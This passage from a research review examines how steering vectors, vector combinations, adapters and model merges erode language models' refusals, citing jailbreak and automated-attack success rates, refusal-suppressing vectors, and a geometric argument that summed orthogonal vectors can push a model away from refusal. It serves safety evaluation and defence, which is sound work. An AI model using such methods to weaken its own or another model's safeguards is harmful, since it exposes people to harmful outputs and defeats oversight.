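Under the jailbreak on the opening, $R^2$ was at least 0.85 for five of the six models. For Qwen 14B, $\gamma_1$ was about −181. If two vectors differ in cosine by 0.1, the fitted line predicts a difference of 18 points in their effects per unit of multiplier, or 27 points at a multiplier of 1.5. On plain requests, $\gamma_1$ for the same model was about −20, so the same difference in cosine corresponds to 3 points at a multiplier of 1.5.

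The exception was Qwen 3B, with an $R^2$ of 0.02. The value was this low only under that one jailbreak, where steering changed the ASR by an average of 1.4 points and there was little variation for the line to fit, so it is weak evidence that the overlap account fails in small models. The same model had an $R^2$ of 0.66 on plain requests and 0.88 under the jailbreak on refusal wording. The other models' $R^2$ values also varied between settings, with a low of 0.61 for Qwen 14B on plain requests. Each line was fitted to only nine points, one for each vector, so the exact values deserve less weight than the consistent direction.

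Cosine similarity also leaves out the length of the vector. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations moves them along the refusal direction by

$$\alpha\,\hat r^\top v = \alpha\,\lVert v\rVert \cos(v, \hat r),$$

so of two vectors with the same cosine, the longer one moves the model further. Li and colleagues found steeper lines in larger Qwen models and took this as evidence of greater sensitivity. Longer steering vectors in those models would produce the same pattern. A deployer who wants to screen vectors should therefore compute the whole product, including the multiplier, and not just the cosine.

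A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the change in ASR. To test this, the researchers removed the overlapping part from each vector before using it:

$$v^\perp = v - (\hat r^\top v)\,\hat r.$$

Trimming the vectors shrank the average change in ASR by 11% for Qwen 3B and by 15% to 25% for the other models. For Qwen 14B under the jailbreak on the opening, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap with this one direction therefore causes part of the effect, but most of the effect remained after trimming.

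Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so a vector can still act along the others after its component along one is trimmed. Later layers may also change the trimmed vector so that it overlaps with the refusal direction again. The first explanation could account for both the strong correlation and the weak effect of trimming. If vectors that oppose $\hat r$ also tend to oppose the other refusal directions, the cosine with $\hat r$ would predict the total effect well even though $\hat r$ accounted for only part of it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses optimisation to find a more effective component to remove.

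*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) first reported that steering models in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The later conference version gives a range of 1% to 13%. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed direction, so trimming that direction from the vector would leave it nearly unchanged. Some of the damage from steering may therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Low overlap with the refusal direction lowers a vector's expected risk but does not show that the vector is safe.

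### Vectors for compliance and formatting

Developers steer models mainly to make them more useful. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors for this purpose from harmless data and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. In their scenario, the developer sets the vector, and attackers can only send prompts to the steered model.

The first vector makes the model more compliant, so it refuses fewer harmless requests. The researchers paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful answer, then extracted the main direction separating the two in the model's activations. They added this vector at nine layers with a multiplier of 1.3. They chose the multiplier on Llama-3-8B by looking for low refusal rates without a loss of answer quality, and used it for all three models.

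The other vector makes the model answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. It is the average difference between the activations for a request with an instruction to use JSON and for the same request without one. Its strength adjusts itself. If $u$ is the vector scaled to length one and $\bar z$ is the average value of $u^\top h$ for requests that ask for JSON, the steered activation is

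$$\tilde h = h + (\bar z - u^\top h)\,u.$$

This moves every activation to the same position along $u$, as though the user had asked for JSON. Nothing in the data or the objective concerns safety.

Both vectors had their intended effects. Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% on Llama-2, from 2% to 0% on Llama-3 and from 18% to 1% on Gemma. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% on Llama-2, from 63% to 69% on Llama-3 and from 69% to 81% on Gemma.

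Both also raised the ASR on 400 plainly worded HarmBench requests, for every model. With compliance steering, Llama-3's ASR rose from 2% to 38.5%. A developer who used it to remove two wrong refusals per 100 harmless requests would also have gotten 146 more harmful answers to the 400 harmful ones. With JSON steering, Llama-2's ASR rose from 0% to 11.5%, or 46 of the 400. The compliance result is far outside the range that Li and colleagues found typical for plain requests, which makes sense because the vector is designed to oppose refusal and acts at nine layers instead of one.

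Xiong and colleagues then used an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request based on the model's answers. Against the unsteered Llama-2, the attack succeeded on 77% of the 400 requests. Its success rate rose to 88.75% with JSON steering and to 95% with compliance steering. On Llama-3, compliance steering raised the success rate from 73% to 93%.

Two other automated attacks, tried on Llama-2 with 50 requests, were weaker. Compliance steering raised the ASR from 10% to 20% for one and from 20% to 34% for the other, while JSON steering raised it to 14% and 26%. The rise from 10% to 14% is only two extra answers, so these JSON results could easily be chance.

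The measured damage to refusals also depends on the judge. The researchers used a second benchmark of harmful requests, SorryBench, and two automated judges of refusal: a small classifier and a language model fine-tuned for that benchmark. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Classifier: original | Classifier: compliance | Classifier: JSON | Language model: original | Language model: compliance | Language model: JSON |
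|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85 | 79 | 75 | 90 | 83 | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25 | 11 | 23 | 86 | 30 | 83 |
| Gemma-7B | 85 | 53 | 70 | 90 | 68 | 85 |

All three models refused less often with either the JSON or the compliance vector, whether a classifier or a language model judged the responses. But the unsteered Llama-3's refusal rate was 25% according to one judge and 86% according to the other. On Llama-2, JSON steering was more harmful than compliance steering according to the classifier, but less harmful according to the language model.

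### The first few output tokens

A formatting vector has no obvious reason to weaken refusals. Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that both vectors change how an answer begins. Earlier research suggested that much of safety training affects only the first few tokens, where a chat model chooses between an apology and a helpful opening. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ splits into two parts:

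$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k}).$$

The first factor covers the opening $k$ tokens and the second covers the rest of the answer, given that opening. Suppose a model opens 98% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and 80% of answers with any other opening are harmful. The ASR is then $0.02 \times 0.8$, or 1.6%. If steering reduces refusal openings to 60%, the ASR rises to $0.4 \times 0.8$, or 32%, even if steering doesn't change how the model continues. A model steered towards JSON tends to start with a bracket instead of an apology, which could raise the ASR in the same way.

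To look for this effect, the researchers collected 125 harmful answers that another model had written to HarmBench requests. They ran the original and steered models over these answers and measured how far their next-token predictions differed at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. On Llama-3 and Gemma, the divergence peaked in the first few tokens and then quickly settled. The peak was higher for the harmful answers than for answers to harmless requests.

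This fits the explanation but does not establish it. After the first few tokens, both models are continuing an answer that is already harmful, so they might predict similar continuations for reasons unrelated to safety. A more direct test would apply the vector only to the opening tokens, or only after them, and compare the ASR. The explanation would also account for some of Li and colleagues' results, since a jailbreak that dictates the opening and a vector that makes refusal openings less likely would act on the same few tokens.

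Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. They projected Llama-3's activations at a late layer onto two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. The researchers caution that such projections are only illustrative, and the refusal results support that caution. Although the two shares were similar, compliance steering lowered Llama-3's refusals on SorryBench by 56 points and JSON steering lowered them by 3, according to the language-model judge.

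### Steering against false refusals

A careful developer might try to stop a model from refusing harmless requests while keeping its refusals of harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé tested five ways of doing this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), using four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In their main experiments, the training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, and they chose the steering strength that best got the model to answer borderline harmless requests without answering harmful ones.

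One of the five methods, partial orthogonalisation, was designed to protect correct refusals. It computes one direction for false refusals, from the difference between borderline and clearly harmless requests, and another for true refusals, from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It subtracts some of the false-refusal direction's overlap with the true-refusal direction, then removes the remaining false-refusal direction from the model's activations. The table shows the results before and after steering, in percent. Llama Guard 2 judged whether answers to harmful requests were safe.

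| Model | Borderline harmless requests answered | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers to harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 91 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 96 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

All four steered models became less safe when the researchers combined each of 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests, the models were about as safe as before, and three scored slightly higher. Their general knowledge, mathematics and fluency also held up, so a developer who didn't test jailbreaks would have approved all four.

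The other methods had the same weakness. All five lowered safety under jailbreaks on all four models, with losses of 19 to 30 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Goyal and Daumé report these as drops of 35% to 55%, relative to the unsteered model's score of 55%. The methods that removed the most false refusals often lost the most safety under jailbreaks. Some of the damage was visible in ordinary checks, since three of the methods also lowered safety on plain requests by 7 or 8 points on Llama-3.2-3B. Including harmful requests in the training examples provided little protection, as leaving them out gave similar results.

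To explain this, the researchers examined activations in the Qwen model. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector trained to make the model answer requests in the harmless region therefore also makes it answer harmful requests that a jailbreak has moved there. This also explains why harmful training examples helped so little, since they covered the region where plain harmful requests lie but not the region where jailbreaks move them. Adding jailbreaks to the training data might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new jailbreaks.

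A second component could use up a steered model's remaining safety margin just as a jailbreak does, although these experiments did not test that.

### Side effects on other safety behavior

Refusal is one of several behaviors that a vector can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with 17 datasets. The datasets cover harmful answers, bias, hallucination, social behavior, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. In each experiment, the researchers steered one behavior and measured the rest. They summarise the side effects as the root of the mean squared change over the $n$ datasets that they were not trying to affect:

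$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}.$$

Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but the average can still hide a serious failure. If one of 16 datasets changes by 20 points and the others do not change, $E$ is only 5.

Social behaviors, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, were among the most affected whichever behavior the researchers steered. In the worst case, a score for social behavior worsened by 76%. Side effects on reasoning averaged below 2%, which again suggests that tests of general ability are a poor way to find safety problems.

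The side effects often differed between models. Making Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests also made it much more likely to agree with toxic statements, but the same intervention had a negligible effect on Qwen's agreement with them. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Two methods that both reduced unsupported factual claims in Llama had opposite effects on another kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the text it was given. Results for a trait on one model therefore don't necessarily transfer to another model, or even to another vector for the same trait.

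By default, the researchers discarded any vector that changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, side effects grew sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. The filter takes little compute, but it checks only harmless instructions, so it can't detect a vector that changes the model mainly on harmful ones.

Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the activations resemble those of the requests it is meant for. This usually reduced side effects compared with unfiltered steering, without making the vector less effective. It worked poorly for steering against bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the harmless instructions used to set the threshold, so the vector switched on too often. On Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against hallucination partly jailbroke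 the model, which answered some harmful requests it had previously refused and showed more explicit bias and worse moral judgement. They generated only 64 tokens per answer, so their tests could have missed harmful content that would have appeared in longer answers.

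## Adding several steering vectors, or steering a modified model

A deployer who wants short, polite answers in German could compute a steering vector for each quality and add all three. Researchers disagree about whether this works. If vectors cancel each other, a vector meant to strengthen refusals could stop working when others are added, but if they don't, a vector that weakens refusals will still weaken them.

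### Whether vectors can be added

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) reports an early test that steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on five traits: short-sightedness, wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. The model answered two-option questions, and the test measured how often it picked the answer that showed the trait. Used alone, every vector except the one for sycophancy could both increase and decrease its trait.

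The researchers then combined the five vectors into one in eight ways. They took the sum or the mean, with or without first scaling each vector by the strength that had worked best for it alone, and either added or subtracted the result. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction. The effect on wealth seeking mostly disappeared, and adding the combined vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration instead of more. Some combinations made it give the same answer to almost every question. Taking the mean reduces each vector to a fifth of its strength, which could explain the weak effects there but not why the sums also failed.

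Adding each vector at its own layer worked better than blending them at one layer. Short-sightedness and wealth seeking changed about as much as when each was steered alone, while the effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less reliable. Van der Weij and colleagues concluded that blending directions at one layer does more damage than interactions between layers.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, took this idea further on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One of their vectors changes the language of the answer, one shortens it, and one suppresses refusals. They found the layer and strength at which each vector worked well alone, then kept those settings when they combined the vectors. They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its $n$ separate scores, which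 include the relevance of the answers:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}.$$

The harmonic mean gives a lower score than the ordinary mean when a combination succeeds at one thing and fails at another. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

On all four models, the language and refusal-suppressing vectors together scored higher on average than written instructions asking for the same behavior. The language and conciseness vectors together generally scored lower than instructions. All three vectors together scored higher than instructions on every model, but results varied more between languages. In that last test, the researchers summed the conciseness and refusal-suppressing vectors at the same layer, so separate layers are not always necessary.

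Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine best when they are nearly orthogonal, though they call their evidence preliminary. The cosine similarities between their three kinds of vector were close to zero, except for a slight overlap between language and conciseness in the later layers. The comparison with instructions is another reason for caution, because a chat model will usually follow an instruction to be brief in German but is trained to resist an instruction to stop refusing. A combination that suppresses refusals can therefore beat instructions more easily, regardless of how much its vectors interfere. Comparing the combination with language steering alone is more informative. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the refusal-suppressing vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped with it most in the later layers.

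Even an average of several vectors can work if they share an aim. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) averaged nine vectors, each tuned to reduce one kind of social bias, such as bias about age or race. On BBQ, a set of questions that test for bias, the averaged vector raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 53.6% to 69.3%, compared with an average of 65.5% when the nine vectors were used one at a time. It also did better on Llama and Qwen models, by smaller amounts.

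Simple algebra suggests why. Suppose each of $k$ vectors is the sum of a shared part $s$ and an individual part $d_i$, and the individual parts are perpendicular to one another and equally long. The mean is

$$\bar v = s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i.$$

Averaging keeps the shared part at full length but makes the combined individual part $\sqrt{k}$ times shorter than any one $d_i$, which is a third of the length with nine vectors. It therefore suits nine vectors that all target bias better than five vectors for unrelated traits. But it would also preserve any unintended tendency to oppose refusal that the vectors share.

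For safety, the most important of these results is that a refusal-suppressing vector kept working alongside one or two others, so a deployer can't rely on interference to neutralise it. The combined vectors also produced harmful answers in other languages, and Kang and colleagues warn that this could help someone evade safety filters that cover only certain languages. A deployer who steers the output language would therefore need to test refusals in that language too. The experiments don't show whether a vector that strengthens refusals would work equally well in combination.

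### Methods that reduce interference

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured two problems with simply adding steering vectors together. Some vectors are much longer than others and dominate the sum. In one layer of a small Llama model, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. Vectors can also cancel or reinforce each other. The cosine similarity was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual tone and an empathetic tone.

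An earlier method, MAT-STEER, deals with this by training the vectors together. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each quality $t$ a vector $\theta_t$ and a gate $G_t$, which decides how strongly the vector acts on each token:

$$\tilde h = h + \sum_t G_t(h)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(h) = \sigma(w_t^\top h + b_t).$$

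The function $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1. Training moves activations from bad answers towards those from good answers, keeps the gates nearly closed where activations are already good, and encourages only a few gates to open at once. It also penalises overlap between the vectors:

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_{t \ne t'} \cos^2(\theta_t, \theta_{t'}).$$

MAT-STEER rescales each activation to its original length after steering it. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. Training a LoRA adapter for each quality and merging the adapters raised accuracy less, to 53.3%, 54.7% and 55.4% respectively.

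ORBIT needs no training, so a deployer can change the set of traits without starting again. It collects the directions associated with all the chosen traits into one subspace and splits each activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. It then measures how far the activation opposes each trait, builds a target direction $t$ that gives more weight to the traits it opposes most, and turns the inside part to face that target:

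$$\tilde h = \lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\, t + h_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose two traits have perpendicular axes, and the part of an activation that lies in their plane has coordinates −3 and −4. This part has length 5. Steering turns it to the target direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, so its new coordinates are 3 and 4. Both coordinates change sign, but the activation keeps its length. An optional step then adds a small push for traits that respond weakly.

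Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of up to three traits drawn from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. For three-trait combinations on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model rated how strongly the answers showed the traits, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 1.86 without steering, 2.21 when the vectors were simply added and 3.83 with ORBIT, with nearly the same coherence for both methods. Better methods for combining vectors therefore also make harmful combinations more effective. Ghasemi and colleagues advise evaluating steering configurations before deployment, particularly when they combine several attributes.

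Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, start from a version of steering that sets an activation's position along a vector to a chosen value instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. When the vectors overlap, the order of the steps matters. For example, $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If an activation starts at the origin, setting its position along $u_1$ to 1 moves it to $(1, 0)$. Setting its position along $u_2$ to −1 then moves it to $(-0.44, -1.08)$, which reverses the first trait.

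Their solution is to describe the activation by coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ such that

$$x = z_1u_1 + z_2u_2 + \text{(a part outside their span)}.$$

Changing one coordinate doesn't change the other, so the order no longer matters. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the researchers steered one trait and measured how much its score varied as they changed the strength of another. For pairs of highly correlated traits, the variation fell by nearly half, from 1.51 with plain addition to 0.83 with this method. The researchers acknowledge that some interference remains.

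The same paper also shows that plain addition of vectors meant to improve safety can make a model less truthful and more toxic. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards truthfulness, lower toxicity and less bias. Plain addition lowered the truthfulness score from 63% to 54% and the toxicity score, where higher is better, from 89% to 81%. The paper's orthogonalised method raised these scores to 78.5% and 95%. They are not comparable with MAT-STEER's published scores, because the unsteered models scored very differently.

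None of the main evaluations of these three methods measures how often a steered model refuses harmful requests. The closest measures are the toxicity questions and the ratings for deception and evil. A model could do well on a multiple-choice test of toxicity and still answer a request for help with a poison.

### Orthogonal vectors can erode refusal together

Making steering vectors orthogonal to one another doesn't make them orthogonal to the refusal direction. For example, if the refusal direction points right, two steering vectors of equal length could point up-left and down-left, each at 135 degrees to it. These vectors are perpendicular to each other, but their vertical parts cancel when added, so the sum points directly away from refusal.

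The general case takes only a few lines. Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be mutually orthogonal vectors of length one, and let each have cosine $-c$ with the refusal direction $\hat r$, which also has length one. Their sum $s$ moves the activations along the refusal direction by

$$\hat r^\top s = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat r^\top v_i = -kc.$$

Because the vectors are orthogonal, the squared length of the sum is $k$. Its cosine with the refusal direction is therefore

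$$\cos(s, \hat r) = \frac{-kc}{\sqrt{k}} = -c\sqrt{k}.$$

Such vectors can exist only if $kc^2 \le 1$, because $kc^2$ is the squared length of the projection of $\hat r$ onto their span, and projecting a unit vector can't make it longer. For $c = 0.3$, there can be at most 11 such vectors.

| Vectors with $c = 0.3$ | Shift along refusal when added | Shift when averaged | Cosine with refusal direction |
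|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.42 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.60 |
| 8 | −2.4 | −0.3 | −0.85 |
| 11 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −0.99 |

Each of the four vectors in the third row could pass a safety test alone, as in the safety-margin example, but adding all four uses up four times as much of the margin as adding one. Averaging them prevents this growth but also weakens their intended effects. If a deployer averages the four vectors and then rescales the result to length one, the shift is −0.6, twice that of a single vector.

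This is a geometric calculation, not a measurement of any model. It assumes that the vectors act at one layer, that one direction represents refusal, and that every vector points away from refusal. If the signs were random, the shifts would partly cancel and typically total about $c\sqrt{k}$, or 0.6 for four vectors. Some of Li and colleagues' trait vectors raised the attack success rate and others lowered it, so real sets may often fall between these cases. A deployer who chooses several vectors to make a model more agreeable would be closer to the worst case.

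A cosine of −0.3 is realistic. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, the vector for a compliant persona had a cosine with the refusal direction of −0.18 on Llama and −0.28 on Qwen, while random controls stayed within 0.05 of zero. On Llama, that vector alone removed nearly all refusals, so a vector with even a modest cosine can have a large effect.

The geometry also shows that all three methods can leave refusal unprotected. MAT-STEER's overlap penalty is zero for any set of orthogonal vectors, however strongly they all oppose refusal. Ogasawara and colleagues' coordinates change how far the activation moves along each original vector, but each move still includes that vector's refusal component. ORBIT leaves the part of an activation outside its subspace unchanged, which would protect refusal only if the refusal direction also lay outside the subspace. With four trait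 axes like those in the table, $kc^2 = 0.36$, so more than a third of the refusal direction's squared length lies inside. If the activation opposes all four traits equally, ORBIT's target direction has a cosine of −0.6 with refusal.

A better screen than checking pairs of vectors for overlap is to add up their signed shifts. For vectors added at one layer with strengths $\alpha_i$, the total is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert v_i\rVert\cos(v_i, \hat r).$$

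A large negative total is a warning but, as with a single vector, a total near zero is not proof of safety.

### Steering a model that carries an adapter

An adapter can contribute to the same sum, since *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that a LoRA layer often acts like a shift along one direction. The adapter may already have moved the model along the refusal direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured such shifts for LoRA adapters trained on insecure code. The adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct moved activations away from refusal by 2.4 on the paper's scale, while an adapter for the version without chat training moved them towards refusal by 5.4. Measurements on one model may therefore be misleading for another, even when the training data has the same purpose.

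A deployer may also want to reuse a vector computed before the adapter was trained, but fine-tuning may have changed the direction the vector is supposed to follow. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models on reasoning and general dialogue for ten passes over the data. After each stage, they recomputed the refusal direction and compared it with the original. In all three models, the direction gradually drifted from the original. It changed most sharply early in training, and it changed strongly in the layers closest to the output. Limiting how far training could move activations along the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which supports the idea that drift contributes to that loss.

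Sampling error accounts for some of the difference between an old direction and a new one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recomputed refusal directions from resampled sets of prompts on the same model. The cosine similarities were mostly above 0.9, but they were between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers of chat-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. In those layers, a similarity of 0.75 between a base model and its adapted version would not show that the direction had drifted.

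Recomputing a steering direction after the model changes does not always improve it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which uses the refusal direction during safety training, tried updating the direction as the model changed. The updated directions were very unstable and often failed to control refusals, so the method uses a direction computed in advance.

The most direct test of reuse comes from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat and a published medical fine-tune of it, computed a refusal direction for each, and built each direction into the weights of the medical model. Their edit changes a layer's weight matrix $W$ to

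$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top W.$$

For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes $Wx + \alpha\,(r^\top Wx)\,r$, so the edit acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the layer's original output along $r$. The researchers tried both directions at two layers, the one that gave the best direction in the chat model and the one that gave the best direction in the medical model. The table shows the attack success rate in percent for GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string to the request, and for an attack that changes how the model samples its words.

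| Direction computed on | Layer chosen from | GCG | Sampling attack without the chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 31 | 18.4 |
| Chat model | Medical model | 4 | 10.8 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 20 | 11.6 |
| Medical model | Medical model | 25 | 16.4 |
| Medical model | Chat model | 27 | 18.6 |

The original chat model's direction worked better than the medical model's own, but mainly at the new layer. A deployer who kept the old layer along with the old direction would have lost most of the protection against GCG. With the chat format in place, the sampling attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time without an edit, and the edit that worked best against GCG raised that rate slightly, to 2.8%.

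The best layer changed in four of the five fine-tuned models that Chhabra and colleagues examined. It moved by only one or two layers in the Llama models, but from layer 31 to layer 21 in a medical version of Gemma-2-9B. The best token for computing the direction also changed in four of the five models.

The two directions came from different tokens, which complicates the result. The chat model's direction came from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer, and the medical model's came from four tokens earlier. Chhabra and colleagues found that an edit along the chat model's direction responded much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones at the last token, while an edit along the medical model's direction responded almost equally to both. They didn't report an edit using a direction computed on the medical model at the last token, which might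 have worked just as well. The comparison also covers only one fine-tuned model, and it tests a change to the weights, not a vector added at run time or a stack of adapters.

Even a vector that still points in the right direction can have a different effect once an adapter is active. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained a LoRA adapter to make a model detect when it was being steered. Two simple formulas, one for the model with the adapter and one for the model without it, predicted fairly well how an injected vector would change later activations, but they predicted changes in different directions. The change predicted for the original model did not trigger detection in the adapted one. This adapter was trained to change the response to steering, so an adapter for medical notes would probably have a weaker effect. Still, comparing vectors at the layer where the deployer adds them would miss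 this kind of change.

If a steering vector doesn't work directly on another model, it may be possible to translate it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted a map between the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and used it to transfer a vector that removes refusals. The transferred vector had the same effect as one computed on the target model, in a test that averaged 15 samples at each steering strength. An adapted model should be much closer to its base than these two models are to each other, but the paper did not test one.

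### Steering a merged model

None of these experiments steers a merged model or a stack of adapters, so they don't show whether a vector that fits each parent also fits the merge. For small weight changes, a rough calculation is possible. Let $r_0$ be the difference in mean activations that defines the base model's refusal direction, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the changes that two components make to it separately. With strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the combined model has approximately

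$$r \approx r_0 + \lambda_1\Delta_1 + \lambda_2\Delta_2.$$

Suppose $r_0$ has length one and each component alone adds a perpendicular change of length 0.5. The base model's direction then has a cosine of 0.89 with the direction in either adapted model. If both components run at full strength and their changes are identical, the cosine falls to 0.71. It falls to 0.82 if the changes are perpendicular to each other, and returns to 1 if they are opposite. Averaging the components, so that each runs at half strength, keeps the cosine at 0.89 or above in all three cases.

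By this calculation, a base model's refusal vector should fit an average of two fine-tuned models at least as well as it fits the worse match of the two. But it may fit a stack of components added at full strength less well than it fits a model with any one of them. The calculation ignores interactions between components and doesn't apply to TIES. It also doesn't predict the best layer, which changed in most of Chhabra and colleagues' models after a single fine-tune.

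## Ways to restore or protect safety in a combination

If a combination refuses too few harmful requests, the deployer can edit its weights or activations, or add a safety component that acts mainly on harmful requests. Earlier sections described two such measures: adding safety questions to the search for merge weights, and training LoRI's sparse task adapters on top of a safety adapter. Researchers have tested most other repairs on a model with a single modification. Those tests show that a repair can work, but not that it keeps working after the deployer adds another component. The exception is *LED-Merging*, whose experiments include merges with a second task model.

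### Merging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version

The simplest repair needs no safety data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned a chat model on a task and then averaged the result with the chat model they had started from:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{task}}.$$

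They did this for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on four tasks: reasoning, medical advice, coding and calling software tools. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one that performed best on validation data. Fine-tuning raised the ASR on AdvBench in every setting. Merging often brought the ASR back close to the chat model's level while keeping the task skill. It also recovered most of Llama-3's lost ability to follow instructions. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to regularise training, reduced the ASR only slightly.

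Farn and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, so their linear merge is equivalent to running the chat model with the task adapter at strength $\lambda$. The formula rearranges to $\theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{task}} - \theta_{\text{chat}})$. A deployer whose software accepts a scale for each adapter can apply the repair without merging anything.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this repair as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned four chat models on GSM8K and tested them on DirectHarm, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers and GSM8K accuracy.

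| Model and measure | Chat model | After fine-tuning | Merged with chat model | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B: harmful answers | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B: mathematics | 22.7 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2-7B: harmful answers | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
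| Qwen2-7B: mathematics | 58.4 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics | 54.6 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 |

On the first three models, merging with the chat model removed at least 80% of the increase in harmful answers and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. On Qwen2.5, it removed only about half of the increase and also erased half of the model's gain in mathematics. Neither study tested jailbreaks, and their main results do not include false refusals.

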